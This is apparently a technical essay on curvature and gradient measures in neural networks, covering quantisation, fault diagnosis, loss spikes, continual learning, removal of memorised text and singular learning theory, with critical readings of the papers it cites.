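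If rounding moves the weight of 6 in the earlier classifier to 5.8 or 6.2 with equal probability, the curvature formula predicts the average rise in loss to within 1 per cent. If the weight is instead set to zero, the estimate from slope and curvature together is less than a tenth of the true rise.

Rounding and removal also require different rankings of the weights. The expected increase in loss from rounding is ½hσ², which doesn't include the weight's value, w, while the diagonal curvature score for removal is ½hw². Two weights of 0.01 and 1 with the same curvature and error variance are equally sensitive to rounding, but the second has a removal score 10,000 times higher.

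Most of these experiments also rank whole layers or matrices, so errors in the curvature of single weights can average out. Li and colleagues instead tested single weights by keeping the most sensitive 1 per cent at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 3 bits. Choosing these weights using gradients from the rounded model worked better than using gradients from the original. Even in this test, the selected weights kept almost exactly their trained values, whereas pruning would have set the lowest-scoring weights to zero.

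## Gradient norms and curvature as signs of faults in training

Engineers use fault diagnosis to find which part of a network is responsible when training goes wrong. Debugging tools such as AutoTrainer already monitor gradients and flag any that vanish or become very large. Jahan and Rahman (2025), in *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, conclude that curvature can locate faults more effectively than gradients alone.

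### Noise in attention layers

Jahan and Rahman studied three networks with attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input counts. HAN classifies documents by weighing the words in each sentence and then the sentences. A 3D-CNN classifies videos, and DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies text by sentiment. The team had no real faults to study, so during training they added noise to each attention weight, equal to α times a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. They trained each setup once with noise and once without.

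They then estimated the trace and some of the eigenvalues of each layer's Hessian.

| Network and layer | Trace | Reported eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| HAN, words | −5.72 | −0.4186, −0.0007, 0.4493 |
| HAN, sentences | 2.86 | −0.0007, 0.0061, 0.0387 |
| 3D-CNN, spatial | 1.92 | −0.0004, 0.0103, 0.0228 |
| 3D-CNN, temporal | 4.37 | 0.0095, 0.0222, 0.0583 |
| 3D-CNN, cross-attention | −2.11 | −0.2016, −0.0005, 0.1274 |
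| DistilBERT, query | −2.24 | −0.1473, −0.0023, 0.0611 |
| DistilBERT, key | 3.12 | 0.0049, 0.0150, 0.0483 |
| DistilBERT, output | 1.75 | −0.0006, 0.0150, 0.0483 |

Each of the three networks has one layer with a negative trace, and the loss changed most when noise was added to that layer. Random guessing would pick the right layer in all three networks with probability 1/18. This is encouraging, but the comparison relies on single runs and on judging the loss curves by eye.

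Jahan and Rahman also measured interactions between parameters in HAN. The strongest was −0.68, between W₂ in the word attention and S₁ in the sentence attention. Adding noise to W₂ and W₁, which is also in the word attention, increased the share of inconsistent predictions on a fixed test set from 5 to 30 per cent. When they lowered the learning rate for these two parameters, the interaction weakened to −0.41 and the share fell to 10 per cent.

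### What a negative trace means

In the three layers with negative traces, the loss curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others, a shape called a saddle. The word attention has one eigenvalue of −0.42 and another of 0.45, and the other two layers also each have a clearly positive eigenvalue. Jahan and Rahman describe these layers as concave, but a concave loss would curve downwards in every direction. Some negative curvature is normal in trained networks, so it is not by itself a sign of a fault.

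A negative trace also doesn't imply that noise will do damage. As with the rounding errors in the previous section, the expected change in loss is half the variance of the noise times the trace. With α = 0.1, the expected change is −0.029 for the word attention and +0.014 for the sentence attention, so a little noise in the word attention, the supposedly fragile layer, should slightly lower the loss on average.

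The slope term averages to zero over many draws of noise, but in a single draw its typical size is α times the gradient norm. W₂ had a gradient norm of about 1.25, which gives 0.125 for α = 0.1. That is more than four times the average curvature effect for the whole layer, so the result of one noisy run may have depended more on the gradient than on the curvature.

The largest positive eigenvalue is a more plausible warning sign than the trace, because steep upward curvature can make training overshoot. If gradient descent has learning rate η and the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows once h exceeds 2/η. In all three networks, the layer with the negative trace also has the largest positive eigenvalue, though the margin in DistilBERT is small (0.061 against 0.048). But even at a learning rate of 0.1, the limit would be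 20, far above any eigenvalue in the table, so this simple kind of overshooting can't explain the instability.

### Whether gradients would have found the same fault

Jahan and Rahman are right that a single gradient could not reveal the link between W₂ and S₁, because it contains no information about interactions. But W₂ already stood out by its large gradient norm, and their remedy was to lower the learning rate for W₁ and W₂, which an engineer could have tried after looking only at the gradients. A lower learning rate also shortens every step, which tends to steady training whether or not the parameters interact. To show that the interaction mattered, the team would have needed to lower the learning rate elsewhere in the network and compare the results.

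The paper also states, incorrectly, that gradients alone can measure the diagonal entries of the Hessian. A gradient depends on the distance from the minimum as well as on the curvature.

The larger problem is that no one measured how often each method located faults correctly. A fair comparison would do this for faults planted in many different places. Jahan and Rahman chose where to put the noise and did not test a gradient-based detector on the same runs. Their results suggest that curvature adds information, but not that it locates faults better than gradients do.

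The two researchers later took part in a study that did quantify its results. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted 52 kinds of fault in seven small language models. They compared each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed, using five seeds. Only 68 per cent of the 4,096 faulty configurations measurably changed the model's performance. Using five seeds makes chance results less likely. If a fault had no effect, a single pair of runs would still differ in the expected direction half the time, but all five pairs would do so only once in 32 times.

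Jahan and colleagues trained a detector on these runs. Its F1 score was between 0.83 and 0.91, higher than for four earlier techniques. The F1 score accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector uses 21 measures of gradients and weight updates, along with others such as how widely attention is spread, but no measure of the Hessian. It therefore works well without curvature, although the researchers didn't test whether adding curvature would help.

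The gradient can clearly reveal some faults that hardly show in the loss. In one case, a software library merged three weight matrices into one, but LoRA kept training additions to the old matrices, which the model no longer used. Training finished without an error message. Weights that can't affect the output have a gradient of exactly zero, so checking the gradients of those matrices could have exposed the fault.

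### Gradient norm, curvature and distance

It is also possible to argue that measuring curvature separately is unnecessary because the gradient norm already reflects it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, start from the relation

gradient norm ≈ largest eigenvalue × distance to the minimum

Near a minimum, the gradient is the Hessian times the vector d from the minimum to the current weights. Let d_i be the part of d along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i. Then

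gradient norm = √(sum of λ_i² d_i²)

This gradient norm can't exceed the largest eigenvalue times the length of d, and it equals that product only if the whole displacement lies in the direction of greatest curvature. Otherwise the product may be far above the true norm. In the earlier example with weights a and b, the curvatures are 10 and 0.1 and the distances are 0.001 and 0.5. The gradient norm is 0.051, but the product is 5.0, about a hundred times too large.

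Training tends to create such gaps. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature 10, but shortens it by only 0.5 per cent along a direction with curvature 0.1. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the first distance and 95 per cent of the second remain. Most of the remaining distance is then along directions with low curvature.

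Even where the relation is accurate, a small norm can mean either low curvature or closeness to the minimum. A norm of 0.01 could come from a curvature of 10 at a distance of 0.001, or from a curvature of 0.01 at a distance of 1. In the first case, the weight is almost fully trained and small changes to it raise the loss substantially. In the second, the weight is far from its best value and small changes barely affect the loss.

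Wu and Summa's experiments compare accuracy with the gradient norm of a network's final layer. Across 25 ImageNet classifiers, the Pearson correlation was −0.845, so networks with smaller norms were usually more accurate. Among five versions of ResNet, it was −0.965. The experiments don't measure curvature, and the correlation has a simpler explanation. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the final layer is the prediction error times the layer's input, averaged over the batch, so its norm tends to shrink as the predictions improve.

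The norm is also less useful in practice than these correlations suggest. When Wu and Summa picked the version of a network with the smallest norm from the last 80 training steps, its accuracy was on average 4.2 percentage points below that of the best version. Tuning the procedure for each network reduced the gap to 1.1 points. They report that larger norms went with better images for a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They describe their results as illustrative and warn against comparing norms between different families of networks.

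### Curvature along the next training step

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature with critical sharpness, which doesn't depend on the distance to the minimum. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the critical learning rate, the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss.

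For the one-weight network with loss 1.5(w − 2)², the slope at w = 3 is 3, so a step with learning rate η moves the weight to 3 − 3η. The loss returns to its starting value at w = 1, where η = 2/3, so the critical sharpness is 3, which equals the curvature. Starting from w = 2.01 gives the same critical sharpness, although the gradient there is a hundred times smaller.

With several weights and plain gradient descent, the quadratic approximation gives

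critical sharpness ≈ (sum of c_i² λ_i) / (sum of c_i²)

where c_i is the part of the gradient along eigenvector i. This is an average of the eigenvalues that gives the most influence to the directions in which the gradient is largest. For a and b it is 0.48, although the largest eigenvalue is 10, because the gradient points mostly along b.

The search doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrows the range. It usually needs five or six forward passes and no Hessian-vector products, which makes it practical for large models. Kalra and colleagues applied it to saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose for the rest of training. This rise was expected and doesn't indicate a fault, because the learning rate η was falling at the same time, which raises the limit of 2/η. The values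 are approximate because the team used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training and had to rebuild Adam's running averages.

Critical sharpness is one number for the whole model, so it can't identify a fragile layer. But it can reveal a conflict between two datasets if one computes the step from the first and measures the loss on the second. When Kalra and colleagues took steps based mostly on mathematics, critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the model's original training text than for the other tasks they measured. These steps would damage performance on the original text unless they were very short. The measurements suggested a mixture with about 70 per cent original text. In actual training, about 60 per cent gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

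### Warnings before the loss jumps

Training a large language model sometimes produces a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may force engineers to return to an earlier saved version. *K2-V2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, found that spikes in the gradient norm and the loss were both more common early in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on its successor with 375 billion parameters, tested whether the gradient norm could predict loss spikes. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a loss spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The late rise may be part of the spike itself, so it leaves little or no time to act.

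Shrinking gradients sometimes precede a loss spike. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces spikes to the running average of squared gradients. Adam divides each step by the square root of this average, which decays when gradients shrink. If the average falls to a quarter of its earlier value, a gradient of a given size produces a step twice as long, so half the curvature is enough to make training unstable. If gradients then start to grow, the average reacts too slowly to shorten the steps in time. In a language model with 187 million parameters, the gradient norms of some layers fell just before a spike, a stage that an alarm triggered only by large gradients would miss.

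Bai and colleagues found that curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, identified loss spikes better than the largest adjusted eigenvalue did. In a small network, the eigenvalue exceeded the stability limit at ten steps, but only seven spikes occurred, all when the curvature along the gradient was also above its limit. In a transformer with 10 million parameters, batch noise made single readings unreliable, so the team required three consecutive readings above the limit. This rule matched all seven spikes, but it uses the reading from the step after the one being tested, so it partly detects spikes that have already begun.

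Curvature can also help identify which component is involved in a fault. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) measures how much of the Hessian's top eigenvector lies in each part of a small transformer. The largest share was in the feedforward blocks between the attention layers, and this share changed markedly around loss spikes. Turning off weight decay in those blocks made spikes less frequent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the component that the measurement identified.

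### Gradient spikes in preference training

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies training on pairs of answers, in which a model learns to prefer the better one. If p is the model's confidence in the right order, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two answers' scores has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), as in the earlier model that answers "yes" or "no". When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, where the model is confidently wrong, the size of the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but the curvature falls by a factor of about 25, from 0.25 to 0.0099.

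The team used Hessian-vector products to measure curvature along each pair's own gradient in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They counted a spike whenever the gradient norm exceeded twice its recent median. Spikes occurred in 21 per cent of the steps that included pairs from the highest-curvature quarter, compared with 5 per cent of the steps that included the low-curvature pairs retained by SAGE, the team's selection method.

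Some of this association follows from how the two quantities are defined. The gradient norm for a pair is (1 − p) times the sensitivity of the score difference to the weights. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature is p(1 − p) times the square of that sensitivity. Doubling the sensitivity doubles the norm and quadruples this part of the curvature, so pairs with high curvature often have large gradients too. Each training step also used 16 pairs, so a spike caused by one pair was also attributed to the other 15. The figures show that high curvature and gradient spikes tend to occur together, but not that curvature predicts problems that the gradient norm would not.

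SAGE itself doesn't use the measured curvature. For each answer it divides the squared slope by the simple curvature formula, which gives

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p

The slope, 1 − p, falls as p rises, and it still does after being divided by the curvature, so the division leaves the ranking of single answers unchanged, even with the small constant that Wu and colleagues add to the denominator. It can change the ranking of pairs, because the method adds the values for both answers and divides by their length. Without the curvature term, accuracy fell from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and from 50.4 to 47.5 per cent on another. Both drops are larger than the variation of about one point between repeated runs of SAGE, but the team reports only one run without the term.

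## Locating the weights that hold a skill or a memorised text

An importance score computed on general data can't distinguish a weight that stores one poem from a weight that contributes a little to everything the network does. Researchers first had to make such distinctions in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and training on a new task tends to overwrite weights that an old task needs. A common remedy is to estimate how much each weight matters to the old task, then keep the important weights close to their old values.

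### Three ways to protect an old task

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, writes three popular methods in the same form. While the network learns the new task, training minimises

new loss + c × sum of Ω_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where w_i* is the weight's value at the end of the old task, Ω_i is its importance and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Elastic weight consolidation, by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), uses the diagonal of the Fisher information as Ω_i. If the old task's loss is at a minimum, moving a weight by s raises that loss by about ½hs², so the penalty can stand in for it. As with rounding, the weight's own value doesn't appear in this formula.

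Memory Aware Synapses, by Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues (2018), uses the network's output instead of its loss. If q is the list of predicted probabilities, then

Ω_i = average over examples of |slope of (sum of squared q) along w_i|

This requires no labels.

Synaptic Intelligence, by Friedemann Zenke and colleagues (2017), records how much each weight contributes to the fall in loss during training:

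Ω_i = (sum over steps of −g_i × change in w_i) / ((total change in w_i)² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. If a weight with constant curvature h moves a distance d to reach its minimum, the loss falls by ½hd². Dividing by d² gives ½h, so in this ideal case the method also measures curvature.

### Why the three methods agree

Benzing found that Synaptic Intelligence works for a different reason. Suppose a weight's gradient over all the data is zero, but its batch gradients are +3 and −3 equally often. Its steps cancel out, so its contribution should be zero. But the method uses the same batch to compute both the gradient and the step. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, it records 9 for every step, because 3 × 3 and (−3) × (−3) are both 9. On average it records g² + σ² instead of g², where g is the gradient over all the data and σ² is the variance of the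 batch gradient.

Adam divides each step by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. The recorded total is then roughly proportional to v/√v = √v, where v approximates the Fisher value. In Benzing's measurements, noise contributed five to six times as much to the total as the quantity the method was meant to measure.

He then separated the two parts. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after training on ten tasks with shuffled digit images or six tasks with photographs.

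| Importance measure | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Synaptic Intelligence, noise removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence, noise only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (elastic weight consolidation) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The noise alone worked as well as the full method. Larger batches have less noise, and with batches of 2,048 Synaptic Intelligence's accuracy fell to 96.2 and 70.0 per cent. A replacement that estimates the square root of the Fisher directly kept accuracy at 97.1 and 74.4 per cent.

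Memory Aware Synapses also approximates the square root of the Fisher. When a network is confident, it puts nearly all the probability on one label, and the gradient of the summed squares of its output probabilities is about twice the gradient of that label's log-probability. The method's score for a weight is therefore roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of that log-probability over examples. If a weight's gradients follow a bell curve centred on zero, this average is about 0.8 times their root mean square. The scores' correlation with the square root of the Fisher was around 0.9 on the digits and close to 1 on the photographs.

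The method based on output gradients and the one based on the path of training both measure something close to curvature, because they take absolute values or squares before averaging. Taking the square root of the Fisher value doesn't change the ranking of the weights, but it makes their penalties less different, so a weight with 100 times the Fisher value gets only ten times the protection. This made little difference on these tasks.

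The average absolute gradient and the mean squared gradient agree less for a weight that matters to very few examples. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.2 on all of 100 examples, and another has a gradient of 0.1 on 99 of them and 10 on the last. Their average absolute gradients are almost equal, at 0.200 and 0.199, but the second weight's mean squared gradient is about 25 times as large.

All three methods give each weight its own penalty, so they ignore interactions between weights. *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, objects that the Fisher matrix is almost never diagonal, although elastic weight consolidation assumes it is. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for adapting speech-recognition models, uses K-FAC to include interactions within each layer. It multiplies the new task's gradient by the inverse of the old task's curvature before choosing which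 directions to train. A direction with high curvature on the old task therefore needs a very large gradient on the new task to be chosen.

### Curvature added to an output gradient

Yin, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Continual Learning for Steganalysis*, argue that Memory Aware Synapses misjudges some weights because equal gradients can hide unequal effects. If two weights both have a slope of 1 and move by 0.1, the output changes by 0.10 where the curvature is zero and by 0.15 where it is 10. Their network does steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. For each example, they replace the gradient size |g| with

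|g| × (1 + ln(1 + κ)), where κ = |h| / (1 + g²)^(3/2)

Here h is the second derivative of the output's squared length, and κ is modelled on the formula for how sharply a drawn curve bends. With g = 0.1 and h = 10, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.34. With g = 10 and the same h, κ is 0.01 and the score barely changes. If g is zero, the score is zero however large the curvature is, so the formula can't identify a weight that the gradient misses.

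The team trained one network on four ways of hiding messages, in the order shown, and then tested it on all four.

| Hiding method | Separate network for each (%) | No protection (%) | With protection (%) | Change from protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 91.7 | 77.2 | 83.2 | +6.0 |
| S-UNIWARD | 89.2 | 75.0 | 79.5 | +4.5 |
| HILL | 88.8 | 80.5 | 85.8 | +5.3 |
| UTGAN | 86.4 | 85.5 | 81.7 | −3.8 |

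Protection raised accuracy on the three older tasks by 4.5 to 6 points and lowered it on the newest by nearly 4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the method also changes how importance accumulates over tasks, giving extra influence to a weight's highest past score. Yin and colleagues report that both changes improved on plain Memory Aware Synapses in a separate test.

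### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

Continual learning methods protect what a model has learned for a whole task. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to separate what a model has memorised from what it uses generally, without first labelling the data as one or the other.

The experiments used OLMo 2 7B, whose training text is public. K-FAC has two tables for each weight matrix W, one for inputs and one for output slopes, and each table has its own eigenvectors. Pairing an output eigenvector u_i with an input eigenvector v_j gives a component of W that takes input along v_j and produces output along u_i. The component's curvature is λ_i × μ_j, the product of the eigenvalues of u_i and v_j. W is the sum of all these components, each multiplied by a coefficient C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.

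The team estimated the tables from about 20 million tokens, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. They then kept components in descending order of curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. For example, if the output eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the input eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the four curvatures are 40, 10, 4 and 1. The first is 73 per cent of the total, so the team would delete the other three components. They edited two feedforward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and did not retrain the model.

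The ranking leaves out the coefficient C_ij, whereas the diagonal curvature score in this basis would be ½λ_iμ_jC_ij². The edit may therefore delete a component with low curvature and a large coefficient even when deleting another would raise the loss less. However, the purpose is to find components that few examples use, not to keep the average loss as low as possible.

Before the edit, the model could continue each memorised passage word for word from its opening. The table compares the edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to train a mask over individual weights. All figures are percentages except perplexity.

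| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites passages from training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Recites historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
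| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

The BalancedSubnet mask suppressed passages like those used to train it but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both. It also damaged arithmetic and recall of facts much more than BalancedSubnet did at a similar perplexity, so general damage can't explain those losses. It did little harm to performance on questions that supply the necessary information. The gain in logic is small enough to be due to chance, and average accuracy over the same benchmark's 27 tasks fell from 49.9 to 47.5 per cent.

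In one mathematics problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms it seldom uses for anything else. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised passages. When they changed the position of the prompt, the average stretch of text the model recited exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect further training could bring back more.

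Finding these components may not require curvature. The team also tried singular value decomposition, which uses only the weights to split a matrix into components ordered by strength. On the 7B model this left 3.0 per cent of passages and 17.5 per cent of quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. On a 1B model the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 28 per cent of quotations, compared with 40 per cent for singular value decomposition. The team tuned the two edits separately and used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit.

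Curvature did better in an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. Both edits reduced the share of memorised labels that the network reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. After the curvature edit, the network gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of those images, compared with 58.9 per cent after the other edit and 10.5 per cent before. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent without retraining.

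### Why averaging makes memorised directions look flat

Earlier studies associated memorised examples with high curvature, since a small change to the weights can ruin a word-for-word recitation. Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with the link between memorised text and low curvature by noting that the high curvature is in the loss on a single example, while the low curvature is in the average loss over many examples.

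Suppose curvature is averaged over 1,000 examples. A direction that all of them use, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average of 1. Another direction is used only for one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.1, so it ranks below the shared direction even though it is 100 times sharper on that passage. Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions largely cancel in the average, but "are diluted" would be more accurate, because Fisher curvature can't be negative.

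*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies a simple linear model with the same kind of division. Some of its features only identify individual examples, so they don't help predict correct labels in general but can help the model fit wrong ones.

Averaging doesn't distinguish a memorised passage from a rarely used skill, though. If 5 of the 1,000 examples involve arithmetic and a direction has a curvature of 20 on each of them and zero on the rest, its average is also 0.1, and the edit would treat it like the memorised passage. This may be why arithmetic suffered. The same direction would rank higher on a sample with more mathematics, just as scores computed on mathematics problems protected different units than scores computed on books did.

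The same dilution poses a risk for methods that put new knowledge into flat directions. *CurvDelta* (2026) edits a model only along K-FAC directions with low curvature on the data where performance should be preserved. If no permitted direction has curvature above κ, the predicted rise in loss is at most ½κ times the squared length of the edit. But this bound applies only to the average loss, so a skill that is rare in that data could still degrade badly.

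Curvature can also be measured with respect to a network's input instead of its weights, which gives evidence of memorisation but does not show where it is stored. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), the curvature for training images and validation images diverged as image generators began to memorise. The curvature at a single image did not reflect how many copies of that image were in the training set.

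### From gradient attributions to trained masks

The curvature edit deletes the same components for every input. Parameter decomposition instead learns a set of components and tries to determine which of them the network needs on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which each component is a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network. The components must add up to the original parameters, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

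Testing every combination of components would take too many runs. Braun and colleagues instead estimated each component's importance from the gradient of the network's outputs, much as the first-order score estimates a weight's importance from the gradient of the loss. They kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the original output.

They acknowledged that such estimates become unreliable where gradients are small. For example, the earlier classifier with w = 6 gives the right answer a probability of 0.998. The slope gives an estimated fall of 0.015 if the weight is removed, but the actual fall is 0.498, more than 30 times larger.

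Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, abandoned gradient attributions. They argued that an inaccurate attribution activates the wrong component, which is then trained to perform another component's function. They also wanted to avoid choosing the number of active components, k, in advance and storing many components that are each as large as the full network.

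The method splits each weight matrix into components that read along one direction and write along another. A small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Each component is then multiplied by a random number between g and 1, and training requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes every g towards zero. A component can therefore have g = 0 on an input only if the output stays the same however much of that component is removed.

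Masking random combinations of components also reveals interactions between them. If two components cancel each other, like the weights in the earlier network that outputs u − v, independent random masks will sometimes remove one without the other, so training has to mark both as important.

In small networks designed so that the right components were known, the new method's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions. Their lengths were within about 3 per cent of the correct values, while the gradient-based method's components were roughly 10 per cent too short. This result favours the new method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients, because the new method changed both the form of the components and the way of selecting them. Bushnaq and colleagues blame one of the gradient-based method's errors on a poor choice of k.

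In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random masks can miss a harmful combination, so they added a search that uses gradients to find the masks that change the output most. They measured the effect by running the masked network rather than relying on the gradient.

The decomposition used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in the text. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 when only components with importance above zero remained. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the important components left out a substantial part of what it had learned. The results also held only against a short search for harmful masks. The divergence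 between the masked and original models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable.

### The local learning coefficient

The search for parameters that can change without affecting the output comes partly from singular learning theory, which studies models whose loss is flat in many directions. Second derivatives give little information in those directions, as in the earlier example of a weight with loss (w − 1)⁴. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss rises by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to ε raised to a power λ, called the local learning coefficient, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor.

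For a single weight with its minimum at zero, the volume is simply a width.

| Loss | Curvature at the minimum | Width where the loss is below ε | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 200 | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 for every w | 0 | the whole range | 0 |

The coefficient distinguishes the last two rows, which curvature can't tell apart. But it is the same for the first two, even though the second weight is 100 times more sensitive. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the coefficient is half the number of parameters, however strong the curvature is. It therefore measures how complex a solution is, and is a poor guide to which weight's removal would do the most damage.

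If a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u²v⁴, every second derivative at the origin is zero. The learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold ε falls, is 1/4 for this loss and 1 for u² + v². Halving ε therefore removes about 16 per cent of the low-loss region for u²v⁴ and half of it for u² + v².

To estimate the coefficient in a real network, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around their trained values, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

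(n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.01, it is about 10.9. Because the method measures the loss at the displaced weights, it includes the higher derivatives. Weights wander further in directions of low curvature, which is why the size of the curvature drops out.

The coefficient can show when a network learns something new. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives theoretical values for a small network that stores several features in two dimensions. Moving from a five-feature solution to a six-feature one raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5, because three parameters that were free become fixed, and each adds 0.5. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the estimate through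 the training of transformers. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), such estimates jump at discrete moments as new internal structure forms.

These jumps are better at showing when a structure forms than where. Researchers can restrict the wandering to one part of a network, but this does not always give a valid estimate. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimator gave stable values for a whole small network and for one of its feedforward blocks, but it gave a negative number for a single dead unit. A true coefficient cannot be negative, and no setting of the estimator corrected the result.
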